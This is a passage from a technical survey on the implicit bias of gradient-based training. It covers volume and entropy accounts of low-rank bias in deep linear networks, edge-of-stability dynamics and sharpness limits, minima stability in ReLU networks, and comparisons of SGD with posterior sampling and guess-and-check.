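The limit is the same as for a shallow network whose prior variance is chosen to maximize the probability of the observed data. Hanin and Zlokapa call this optimal extrapolation, where "optimal" refers to the uncertainty of the predictions, since the average prediction doesn't change. In this example, a single draw from the deeper posterior has a larger random error in unseen directions, because that posterior's uncertainty about them is more realistic.

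Gradient flow from a small balanced start agrees with the mean here. For N balanced factors with one output, the equation for the product implies that the part of θ perpendicular to the training inputs stays proportional to ‖θ‖^(1 − 1/N). If θ starts with length α and ends with length 1, its perpendicular part is at most α^(1/N) at the end. This bound goes to zero with α, so if training reaches zero loss, the endpoint approaches θ*. The convergence is slow in deep networks. With α = 0.000001, the bound is 0.01 for three factors and 0.1 for six.

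## Whether a volume defined by the network's own geometry explains low rank

Under a Gaussian prior on the factors, a wide factorization of fixed depth is not biased toward low rank, yet gradient descent from a small initialization still finds low-rank matrices. *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (Cohen, Menon and Veraszto, 2022) proposes that training from a small initialization favours regions of high volume when volume is defined by the geometry of training instead of by a prior.

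### The metric that the factors induce

A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every small change of a point, and this length can depend on the point. For gradient flow on the factors of W = W_N⋯W₁, the squared length of a change is the sum of the squared changes in all the factors' entries. If the factors are balanced, so that they share the same singular values, this also defines a metric on the product matrix W. Menon and Yu (2025) proved in *An entropy formula for the Deep Linear Network* that the length of a small change in W is the length of the shortest change in the balanced factors that produces it. W then follows the steepest descent of the loss in this metric.

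The metric stretches distances near zero. Suppose the two factors are single numbers. Increasing their product from 1 to 1.1 requires both factors to go from 1 to 1.049, a distance of 0.07. Increasing it from 0 to 0.1 requires both to go from 0 to 0.316, a distance of 0.45.

A volume form gives the volume that the metric assigns to each small region. Cohen and colleagues derived it for d × d matrices, written as W = UΣVᵀ with singular values σ₁ > σ₂ > … on the diagonal of Σ. For depth N it is

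N^(d(d−1)/2) · (σ₁⋯σ_d)^(−(1−1/N)) · ∏(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N)) dΣ dU dV,

where the product runs over all pairs i < j. They rescaled the metric by a constant so that it has a limit at infinite depth, where the volume form becomes

(σ₁⋯σ_d)^(−1) · ∏(log σᵢ² − log σⱼ²) dΣ dU dV.

Ordinary volume, in which every entry of W counts equally, has the factor ∏(σᵢ² − σⱼ²) in these coordinates. Dividing by it gives the density of the new volume relative to the ordinary one. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this density is

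N(σ₁^(2/N) − σ₂^(2/N)) / [(σ₁σ₂)^(1−1/N) · (σ₁² − σ₂²)].

As σ₂ approaches zero, it grows like σ₂^(−(1−1/N)), and at infinite depth like log(1/σ₂)/σ₂. With σ₁ = 1, we get the following values. The last column gives the share of the volume with σ₂ below 0.01 that also has σ₂ below 0.0001.

| Depth | Density at σ₂ = 1 | At σ₂ = 0.01 | At σ₂ = 0.0001 | Share below 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
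| 2 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 62 | 1,390 | 22% |
| 10 | 1 | 380 | 33,500 | 69% |
| Infinite | 1 | 921 | 184,000 | Both volumes are infinite |

In a deep factorization, most of the volume near the rank-one matrices is extremely close to them. By comparison, a Gaussian prior on two 2 × 2 factors favours rank one over rank two by only a logarithmic factor.

### Numerical tests

Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on matrix completion, starting from random matrices with very small entries. They could also simulate infinite depth, because the equation for W has a limit even though no factors remain. In one experiment, they observed only the diagonal of a 20 × 20 matrix, so solutions of every rank from 1 to 20 existed. In about 300 runs per depth, the bias towards low rank was already strong at depth 3. The results at depth 10 and infinite depth were nearly identical, with most runs close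 to rank one.

They then observed the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix, with entries 0.587 and 1.447. The rank-one solutions are those with W₁₂W₂₁ = 0.85, which form a hyperbola in the plane of the two missing entries. In about 3,000 runs at each of four depths (5, 10, 20 and infinite), the endpoints gathered around this hyperbola, and more tightly at greater depth. The volume can account for this trend because it also becomes more concentrated with depth, whereas the effective rank of a matrix can't because it doesn't depend on depth.

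The endpoints also accumulated near the two corners of the hyperbola, where W₁₂ = W₂₁. Volume favors these corners, but rank does not, because every point on the hyperbola has rank one. If both diagonal entries are 1, the infinite-depth density at a distance of 0.001 from the hyperbola is about six times as high near the corner (1, 1) as near (3, 1/3).

A 3 × 3 problem with six observed entries had no rank-one solution but had a two-parameter family of rank-two solutions. Most of 500 runs at infinite depth ended near a single member of this family. Cohen and colleagues estimated the volume of a small cube around that matrix and around each of 24 randomly chosen rank-two solutions. The cube around the matrix near which most runs ended had the largest volume, and the volumes spanned several orders of magnitude.

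The last test confined training to rank-one matrices from the start. A rank-one matrix has a single nonzero singular value σ, and for 2 × 2 matrices the volume density on this smaller space is proportional to σ^(−3(1−1/N)). The volume explanation therefore predicts that training ends at the smallest possible σ, which is 2.034 for the same diagonal as before. In 1,072 runs at depth 20, most endpoints were at or slightly above this value.

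These results are good evidence that volume predicts more than rank does, but weaker evidence that it predicts more than rank and size together. For a rank-one matrix, the nuclear norm and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) both equal σ, so minimizing either one gives the same prediction in the last test. The corners of the hyperbola also have the smallest norm of all the rank-one solutions.

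Size could explain the 3 × 3 result too. The missing entries of the matrix in the cluster were about 1.1, −0.2 and −1.9, but Cohen and colleagues drew two of the missing entries of each comparison matrix from a Gaussian with standard deviation 10. At infinite depth, multiplying a 3 × 3 matrix by ten divides its volume density by a billion. A fairer comparison would use rank-two solutions of similar size. Cohen and colleagues also note that they picked the matrix from the cluster after seeing the results, and that other points might have more volume around them.

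### No theorem connects volume to the endpoint

The volume formulas are proved, but the evidence linking volume to the endpoint of training comes from simulations, and Cohen and colleagues say they aren't ready to make that link quantitative. Low rank itself is unproved even in simple cases. *The geometry of the deep linear network* (Menon, 2024) lists as an open problem whether gradient flow converges to rank one when the only observations are W₁₁ = W₂₂ = 1.

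The volume can't explain low rank from every start, since starting from a small multiple of the identity leads to the identity matrix, which has full rank. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, at infinite depth, any compact set of full-rank solutions attracts nearby paths at a positive rate. A large volume near the rank-one solutions therefore doesn't draw training away from full-rank ones.

None of their runs used two factors, but we can solve Menon's problem by hand in that case. W₁₁ is the inner product of the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁, and fitting it changes only these two vectors. If the vectors start tiny, their sum grows and their difference shrinks, so both end up with length 1 in the direction of their initial sum. The same happens to the second row of W₂ and the second column of W₁ when fitting W₂₂. If θ is the angle between the two initial sums, training ends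 with W₁₂ = W₂₁ = cos θ, and the smaller singular value of W is 1 − |cos θ|.

If the entries of both 2 × 2 factors start as independent Gaussians, θ is uniformly distributed. The smaller singular value then ends below 0.01 in about 9% of runs and above 0.1 in 71%. So at depth 2, most runs don't end close to rank one, even though the volume density is infinite at rank one.

The volume density along the line W₁₂ = W₂₁ is proportional to 1/√(1 − cos²θ), which matches the distribution of cos θ. But volume doesn't explain why every run ends on this line, because at a fixed positive determinant, the density is only 29% lower where W₁₂ and W₂₁ differ by 2.

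The agreement along the line also depends on the width. Suppose W₂ is 2 × 100 and W₁ is 100 × 2, again with small independent Gaussian entries. The two initial sums are now random vectors in 100 dimensions, so they are nearly perpendicular, with cos θ typically around 0.1. Training ends near the identity matrix, far from rank one. The volume is the same as before because it depends only on the product matrix. So in this problem the endpoint depends on the distribution of starting points, which the volume does not reflect.

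Volume and low rank might go together in the deeper networks for a simpler reason. The density equals one over the square root of the product of the rates at which a gradient of fixed size moves W in its d² directions, so high volume means slow movement. A small singular value moves slowly, which is also why rank grows one step at a time. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* attributes the low-rank bias to this greedy process, an explanation that doesn't involve volume.

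### Adding noise to make volume matter

Volume predicts where a system ends if the system moves randomly among its possible states and spends time in each region in proportion to that region's volume. Gradient flow instead follows one path downhill from its start, and a start near zero is already where the volume density is highest. The volume also can't supply the randomness as a prior, because the total volume of all matrices is infinite and can't be scaled to a probability of 1. *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network* (2025) discusses a Bayesian reading of these networks, but with a Gaussian prior on the layers.

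Menon suggests that the low-rank bias has an entropic origin, and adds noise to gradient flow to study this. In one version, the noise changes the factors but not their product. It still affects the product indirectly, for the same reason that a point taking random steps tangent to a sphere slowly drifts outward. On average, W then descends E − S/β instead of the loss E, where a larger β means less noise. The entropy S is the logarithm of the volume of all balanced factorizations of W. Menon and Yu derived the formula

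S = constant + ½ ∑ log[(σᵢ² − σⱼ²)/(σᵢ^(2/N) − σⱼ^(2/N))],

with the sum over all pairs i < j.

This volume measures the set of ways to factor a given matrix, while that of Cohen and colleagues measures volume in the space of the matrices themselves. The entropy increases with every singular value, so it favours large matrices of full rank, the opposite of the bias in Cohen and colleagues' volume. For 2 × 2 matrices at depth 2, the entropy is half the logarithm of the nuclear norm, plus a constant.

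Chen, Kotwal and Menon (2025), in *Entropic Regularization in the Deep Linear Network*, showed that for a class of convex losses that depend only on the singular values, the minimum of E − S/β always has equal, positive singular values. For example, if the loss is half the sum of squared entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, gradient flow without noise goes to the zero matrix, but at depth 10 with β = 5, the noise keeps both singular values at 0.3. The class doesn't include matrix completion, which Chen and colleagues leave open.

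Menon and Yu conjecture that in matrix completion, the minimizers of E − S/β approach the solutions that gradient descent finds as the noise vanishes. Taken literally, this fails for any 2 × 2 matrix with a missing entry. The loss stays at zero as the missing entry grows, while S increases without limit, so E − S/β has no minimum at any noise level. The conjecture would need a further condition to keep the matrix bounded.

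Noise that also moves the product matrix would help the volume account more. In Menon's model, if a long-run distribution exists, the probability density of a matrix is proportional to e^(−βE) multiplied by both volumes. The number of factorizations changes little as a 2 × 2 matrix approaches rank one, so the density still grows like σ₂^(−(1−1/N)) and low rank is favoured. This would be a real entropic explanation, but only for noisy training that runs until its starting point no longer affects the result. Cohen and colleagues observed low rank without noise. Menon says that this noise loosely resembles rounding errors and differs from the noise of stochastic gradient descent.

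### The completion problem that runs to infinity

Volume more clearly fails as an explanation on Razin and Cohen's problem, where W₁₂ = W₂₁ = 1, W₂₂ = 0 and only W₁₁ is missing. On the exact solutions, the depth-2 density is 2 divided by the nuclear norm, or 2/√(W₁₁² + 4). It is 1 at W₁₁ = 0, about 0.2 at 10 and 0.02 at 100. The density is therefore highest at the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, but gradient flow started at a matrix with positive determinant sends W₁₁ to infinity.

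Total volume, as opposed to density, could explain why the missing entry W₁₁ grows at depth 2, but not why it grows at greater depths. At depth N, the density falls as |W₁₁|^(−(2−2/N)). At depth 2, this is slow enough that the total volume along the line of solutions is infinite, so any bounded range of W₁₁ holds a negligible share. From depth 3 onwards the total is finite, so volume favours moderate values of W₁₁, yet Razin and Cohen found that the entry grew more strongly at those depths than at depth 2.

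Training stays close to rank-one matrices, where the density is high. But at any given distance from rank one, the density falls as W₁₁ grows, so volume doesn't explain why W₁₁ keeps growing. It grows because the determinant can't change sign during training.

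## How the learning rate limits which minima gradient descent can keep

Most of the results on matrix factorization assume gradient flow or very small steps. With steps of ordinary size, the learning rate rules out some solutions. For the loss λx²/2, which has curvature λ, a gradient descent step with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηλ)x. If λ is below 2/η, the factor lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards the minimum. If λ is above 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started. With η = 0.05, the threshold is 40. At a curvature of 41 the factor is −1.05, so x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows more than a hundredfold in 100 steps. Gradient flow, by contrast, converges to the minimum for every positive λ.

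With many parameters, the same rule applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Gradient descent can therefore settle at a minimum only if the sharpness, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, is at most 2/η. The learning rate can favour one solution over another in nonlinear models, where the Hessian can differ between minima, but not in linear regression, where the Hessian is the same everywhere.

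The model w₁w₂, with target 1 and half the squared error as the loss, has sharpness w₁² + w₂² at a solution. This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 25 at (5, 0.2). Gradient flow from (2, 1) ends near (1.82, 0.55), where the sharpness is 3.6. Gradient descent from the same point with η = 0.6 can't stay there, because the sharpness exceeds its stability threshold of 2/η ≈ 3.3. It jumps across the curve of solutions twice and settles near (1.21, 0.83), where the sharpness is 2.1.

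### Sharpness rises until it reaches the threshold

The endpoint in this example is well below the threshold. Neural networks behave differently. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on all the examples at once and tracked the sharpness. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to keep rising, which they call progressive sharpening. In a standard convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

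At practical learning rates, the sharpness reaches 2/η long before such a peak. In a small network with η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction when the sharpness passed 2/η = 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. Training didn't diverge, however. It entered a regime called the edge of stability, in which the sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η and the loss fluctuated over short periods but kept falling over long ones.

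One experiment shows that the limit on sharpness depends on the learning rate, not on the shape of the loss alone. When Cohen and colleagues cut η from 2/200 to 2/300 midway through training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only at the new threshold. A small enough learning rate avoids the edge but slows training. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at such a rate and 1,000 at a larger one. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, so the threshold doesn't constrain every run equally.

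### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

On a quadratic loss, the oscillation would grow forever. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why it doesn't in neural networks. Their mechanism needs a loss whose curvature changes from place to place, and two parameters are enough to show it:

L(x, s) = sx²/2 − 2s.

Here s is both a parameter and the curvature in the x direction. The term −2s lowers the loss as s grows, so it models progressive sharpening. A step of gradient descent replaces x with (1 − ηs)x and adds η(2 − x²/2) to s.

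Suppose η = 0.05, and x is 0.01 when s reaches the threshold of 40. While x is small, s rises by 0.1 per step, and x alternates in sign and grows in magnitude. After about 48 steps, s is near 44.6 and |x| passes 2. Then s starts to fall, because x²/2 exceeds 2 whichever side of the valley x is on. By step 57, s is back below 40, though |x| is still almost 9. The oscillation then shrinks, and s falls to about 33 before rising again once |x| is below 2. Under gradient flow, x would shrink to zero, and nothing would stop s from growing.

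In a general loss, let u be the sharpest direction, x the displacement along it, and ∇S the gradient of the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L + (2/η)xu + (x²/2)∇S.

The middle term changes sign with x at every step and produces the oscillation. The last term comes from the cubic part of the loss and always pushes towards lower sharpness. The two forces balance when x² = 2α/β, where α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly the loss drives the sharpness up and β = ‖∇S‖². In the two-parameter example, α = 2 and β = 1, so the turning point is |x| = 2.

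### The path with the oscillation averaged out

Damian and colleagues deduce that gradient descent at the edge of stability approximately minimizes the loss subject to the sharpness S being at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. They compare it with a constrained trajectory that, after each gradient step, moves to the nearest point where the sharpness is within this limit and the loss has no slope along the sharpest direction, u. To leading order, this move removes the components of the gradient along u and ∇S and keeps the rest, so training still makes progress in all other directions.

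Their theorem says that gradient descent follows this trajectory, apart from a predictable oscillation, for a number of steps proportional to 1/(η√α). It makes several assumptions:

- The loss keeps pushing the sharpness up along the constrained trajectory.
- Only one eigenvalue is at the threshold.
- The third derivative of the loss changes slowly enough for the cubic approximation to hold.
- The second and third derivatives are smaller in other directions than the worst case would allow.

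Damian and colleagues tested the predictions on a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer, all trained with squared error. Gradient descent stayed close to the constrained trajectory throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily away from both. With logistic loss, the assumption about the third derivative sometimes failed, and they needed a more general version of the equations. The theory also assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it.

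In practice, several eigenvalues often reach the threshold together, and the oscillations then become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid tracking them by averaging over time. The average of x is zero but the average of x², written σ², is not, so the averaged weights follow

dw/dt = −η[∇L + (σ²/2)∇S].

When one eigenvalue is at the threshold, the sharpness stays there only if σ² = 2α/β. Substituting this value removes the ∇S component from the gradient, which gives nearly the same constrained path as before. When several eigenvalues are at the threshold, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The resulting central flow accurately predicted the long-run weights and smoothed loss curves of various practical networks. The loss along this flow falls steadily even while the actual loss jumps.

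The derivation is heuristic, so the main support for central flows is their numerical accuracy. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Berthier, 2026) derives the flow more systematically, though still not rigorously, for a loss g + εh with ε close to zero. Gradient descent then moves among the minimizers of g with sharpness at most 2/η and follows the gradient flow of h there. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends central flows to momentum and Adam, and the extended flows tracked those optimizers on representative networks.

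In these results, the limit on sharpness rules out many solutions regardless of the path training takes. Which of the remaining solutions training reaches still depends on where the constrained flow starts.

### Training on small batches

In practice, networks learn from small random batches, and their full-batch sharpness then settles below 2/η, lower for smaller batches. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) measures "batch sharpness", which is the curvature of each batch's own loss along its own gradient, averaged over batches with weights proportional to the squared length of the gradient. In experiments on two image datasets, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there, whatever the batch size.

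Random batches make the weights fluctuate even in a flat valley, so oscillation alone doesn't show that training has reached a stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished the two cases by suddenly raising the learning rate or shrinking the batches. Before batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the fluctuations grew a little and settled again, but after it had, the same change made the weights leave the valley.

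Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower full-batch sharpness with the self-stabilization mechanism. Noise keeps adding to x², so the force towards lower sharpness stays active even when the curvature alone would make the oscillation shrink. If the noise in the gradient along u has variance v, a balance is possible only when the sharpness is below 2/η by about

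ηβv/(4α).

In the two-parameter example, noise with a standard deviation of 20 would lower the average curvature from 40 to about 37.5. Liao and colleagues found that the formula agreed well with the gaps they measured in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The formula is an approximation because they treat the fluctuations of x and of the sharpness as independent when solving for the balance.

*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) points out that a direction with negative curvature pushes the weights away from a stationary point at every learning rate. The threshold 2/η is therefore not the only boundary between stable and unstable training in modern networks.

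### A large volume doesn't make a minimum stable

Stability and volume both favour flat minima, but by different measures of flatness. Near a minimum with curvatures λ₁ and λ₂, the region where the loss is within ε of its lowest value is an ellipse with area 2πε/√(λ₁λ₂). Suppose minimum A has curvatures 100 and 0.01, minimum B has curvatures 20 and 20, and both fit the data equally well. The square roots of the products are 1 and 20, so the region around A is 20 times as large. If the prior density is the same at both, a posterior sample is 20 times as likely to be near A.

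But with η = 0.05, gradient descent can keep only B. The step factor in A's steep direction is 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4, so under the quadratic approximation, a displacement of 0.001 grows past 1 in five steps. At B, the factor is zero in both directions, so a single step reaches the minimum. Lowering η to 0.015 raises the threshold to 133 and makes both minima stable, but the ratio of their volumes is still 20. The posterior doesn't depend on the learning rate, so it can't reflect this change. The noise in Smith and Le's account can't explain it either, because full-batch gradient descent has no noise.

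The two measures can differ far more in high dimensions. Volume depends on the product of all the curvatures, while stability depends only on the largest. In a model with a million curved directions, raising every curvature except the largest by 1% shrinks the local volume by a factor of about e^4,975 and leaves the sharpness unchanged. An estimate of the local volume around a trained network is therefore not enough to determine whether gradient descent could stay there at a given learning rate.

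Volume and stability can also partly agree. In the model w₁w₂ with target 1, the sharpness along the curve of solutions (a, 1/a) is S = a² + 1/a². Under a standard Gaussian prior, the prior density at a solution is proportional to e^(−S/2). The band of near-solutions is narrower where S is large, but the curve is longer there for each unit of log a, and the two effects cancel exactly. The posterior density of log a is therefore also proportional to e^(−S/2), so the posterior favours low sharpness but has no cut-off. Integrating the density shows that about 13% of posterior samples are too sharp for gradient descent to keep with η = 0.5, and 61% are too sharp with η = 0.9.

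### What stability rules out in function space

Sharpness is a property of the parameters, and by itself it says little about the function that a network computes. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry, in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, connect the two for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and the squared loss. Such a network computes a piecewise linear function f, and its second derivative f″ is zero except at the knots, where the slope changes. They proved that if gradient descent with learning rate η can stably converge to an interpolating solution whose knots don't coincide with training points, then

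∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weight g depends on the training inputs and is large near the middle of the data, falling to zero at the edges. The proof uses the fact that, at an exact fit, the Hessian is the average over the examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters. A large change of slope needs large network weights, which make the output sensitive to the parameters on every example where the unit is active. The sharpness is therefore at least 1 plus twice the integral, and stability requires the sharpness to be at most 2/η.

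If the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and η is 0.5, the bound allows a slope change of at most about 11 at x = 0, but up to about 8,700 at x = 0.9. Larger learning rates therefore force smoother functions, mainly in the middle of the data. The bound holds for every starting point and for random batches, though with random batches it may leave out further restrictions. It gives the norm-based account some support, since the integral is a weighted seminorm (a norm that can be zero for some nonzero functions, here the straight lines). But stability only limits this seminorm and doesn't minimize it.

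When the labels are noisy, stability can prevent gradient descent from fitting every point exactly. *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers n evenly spaced inputs whose labels are pure noise. A function through all the points must change direction about n times, with slopes proportional to n, so its weighted integral grows as n². Gradient descent can settle at such a function only if η shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², however many hidden units the network has.

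With a strict enough limit on the training loss, guess and check returns functions that fit the noisy labels almost exactly. Gradient descent at a fixed learning rate can't settle at a function that interpolates those labels once n is large, so conditioning the posterior on an exact fit excludes every solution where gradient descent could settle.

Qiao and colleagues also showed that the stable functions don't overfit in the interior of the data. Their squared error there falls as n^(−4/5), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate for functions with a bounded total change of slope. Kernel methods can do no better than n^(−2/3) in the worst case. The result assumes that training reaches a loss no higher than the true function's on the same noisy data. Qiao and colleagues checked this assumption in experiments but didn't prove it.

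### Many inputs make it easy to overfit

The guarantee becomes much weaker as the number of inputs grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions. With n training examples, the difference between training and test error still goes to zero for stable solutions, but in the worst case no faster than n^(−2/(d + 1)). For d = 10, halving this bound takes about 45 times as much data. For networks with small weights, the corresponding bound shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4) in every dimension, so 16 times as much data is enough to halve it.

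The weakness comes from units that are active on very few examples. The Hessian averages over the whole training set, so a unit active on one example in a thousand adds little to the sharpness even if its weights are large. A high-dimensional ball can hold an enormous number of such units, each active only on its own small cap near the surface. Liang and colleagues call the result neural shattering.

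In one experiment, a network with 2,048 hidden units was trained on 512 noisy examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with a learning rate of η = 0.9. The sharpness oscillated around 2/η ≈ 2.2, but the units became active on at most about 10% of the data and kept their large weights. The network's squared error was 1.105, about as large as the variance of the noise. With η = 0.01 and an explicit penalty on the squared weights, the error was 0.055.

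High dimension harms generalization on some datasets but not others. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee that depends on how easily single units can cut the data into small groups. If the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional subspaces, the rate depends on m and not on the full input dimension. If they all lie on the surface of a sphere, a unit can isolate any single example, and a network can fit arbitrary labels exactly and still satisfy the stability condition. Real images and text may be closer to the subspace case, but these theorems cover only two-layer networks.

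### Two objections to sharpness

The first objection is that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same product, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weight by ten also changes the sharpness but not the function. A function that generalizes well can therefore sit at a sharp minimum, so sharpness at one parameter setting can't reliably measure how well a function generalizes.

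This doesn't undermine the bound of Mulayoff and colleagues, because it uses the lowest sharpness among all the parameter settings that compute a given function. If even the flattest setting has sharpness above 2/η, gradient descent can't settle at any setting that computes the function. We should also expect the implicit bias of gradient descent to depend on the parametrization, since its steps do. If we rewrite a model in new coordinates and convert the prior along with it, every function keeps its prior volume, but gradient descent in the new coordinates takes a different path and may have a different set of stable minima.

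The other objection is that sharpness predicts generalization poorly. Cohen and colleagues (2021) explicitly did not claim that the two are connected. With the logistic loss, sharpness can fall just because the classifier becomes more confident. For a single example with input 1, increasing the weight from 5 to 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged but lowers the curvature from 0.0066 to 0.000045. This drop in curvature is also why logistic regression with large steps eventually stops oscillating.

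Damian and colleagues did find that full-batch gradient descent generalized better with larger learning rates in one standard setting, as one would expect if lower sharpness helped. But the learning rate changes the whole path of training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharpness. In the neural shattering experiment, the network limited to a sharpness of about 2.2 overfitted badly, while the one with the weight penalty had a stability threshold of about 200 and an error 20 times smaller.

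## Trained networks compared with randomly sampled networks that fit the data

The strongest evidence for the prior-volume explanation comes from ordinary classifiers. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several tasks, counted how often training ended at each function, and compared these frequencies with an estimate of the posterior.

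### A million training runs

In this comparison, a function is the list of labels a network gives to a small test set. In the main experiment, networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 MNIST images. The test set had 100 other images, each with two possible labels, so there were 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. Every run began with new random weights and stopped after the first epoch with no training errors.

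Sampling random networks until one fits 10,000 training images would be infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues used the Gaussian process that random networks approach at infinite width. They treated the labels as regression targets of +1 and −1, drew a million sets of test outputs from the posterior, and took the sign of each output as the predicted label.

The two sets of frequencies were closely correlated. The same few tens of labellings made up 90% of the probability for each method. The two probabilities of a frequent labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability over all 10^30 labellings is only 10^(−30). The two methods had 913 labellings in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. Random sampling did slightly better, with an average test error of 1.61%, compared with 1.88% for the trained networks.

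Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for convolutional networks on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for Adam and other optimizers. They also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient flow at infinite width. The sampled labellings accounted for only 65.8% of the probability under SGD, so the posterior predicted the trained networks better than this idealized version of gradient descent did.

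Mingard and colleagues explain the match with a heuristic argument. A function's posterior probability is proportional to the volume of parameters that compute it. Its probability under training is the volume of starting points that lead to it, called its basin of attraction. Parameter volume varies between functions by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so basin size should broadly follow it unless training favours some functions by similarly large factors. They compare this to evolution, which tends to find the RNA structures that random genotypes often produce. The reasoning can fail, as it does in the binary perceptron, where isolated solutions have exponentially more volume than dense clusters, yet many algorithms almost never reach the isolated solutions.

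### Where the match weakens

The posterior in the main experiment differs from the one that guess and check would sample. As Pakman and colleagues point out, the infinite-width approximation doesn't directly apply to finite networks. The regression targets also require an output near +1 or −1 on every training image, while guess and check for a classifier requires only the correct sign, so the experiment's samples probably have larger margins than those from guess and check.

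For networks trained with the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss when there are two classes), Mingard and colleagues conditioned only on correct labels. This required them to estimate the probabilities by expectation propagation, Minka's Gaussian approximation. The two probabilities were still strongly correlated but further from equal, possibly because of this approximation.

Some of the remaining differences, which Mingard and colleagues describe as second-order effects, are large in practice. With Adam, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14%. The posterior doesn't depend on either setting. Mingard and colleagues think the prior mostly explains why overparameterized networks generalize at all, and they treat how tuning improves a network that already generalizes as a separate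 question.

The match was much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. Training also found the labellings of 99.3% of the posterior samples, but only 24.3% of the training runs ended at a labelling that appeared among those samples. They attribute the weaker match to a less concentrated posterior, in which differences in volume no longer outweigh other factors. With correct labels, the correlation became tighter as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

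### Guess and check with up to 32 images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran guess and check itself on finite networks and reported test accuracy comparable to that of SGD. They drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The computation required limited them to two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. Labels chosen by coin flips would fit 32 images about once in four billion tries. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, enough to fit the training images while getting 10,000 test images wrong. Bad solutions therefore existed, but random guesses seldom found them. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this.

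The match between SGD and guess and check depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. As with a linear classifier, scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits its training images lowers the loss. They therefore normalized the weights of each layer before computing the loss, and compared only networks with similar normalized losses. They noted that SGD would do much better without grouping the networks by loss, because most of the networks from guess and check have higher losses.

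A low normalized loss is associated with a large margin, so a match within a group would suggest that networks with similar margins generalize about equally well, whichever method finds them. But the volume hypothesis is about typical solutions, and a typical guess-and-check solution has a small margin.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that even the match within groups came from a poor choice of starting weights for SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish as soon as the network classifies every training image correctly. SGD then practically stops while the margin is still small. The same thing happens in logistic regression after one very large step.

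Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialization, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted labels.

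They also started SGD from solutions found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. With so few images, the solutions that generalize best therefore take up only a small part of the volume.

The choice of normalization affects how networks of different widths compare. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Peleg and Hein divided it by its largest gradient with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images. Their normalization is more closely related to an image's distance from the decision boundary. Among guess-and-check networks with similar losses, the wider ones generalize better under the first normalization and worse under the second.

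Because of this ambiguity, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain test accuracy. Greater width improved SGD but left guess and check almost unchanged. Greater depth consistently hurt guess and check and either hurt SGD or made no difference to it. They found the same pattern in fully connected and residual networks. But Alexander and colleagues proved that in matrix factorization, guess and check gets worse with width and better with depth, so neither the width effect nor the depth effect is general.

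### Estimating volume without guessing

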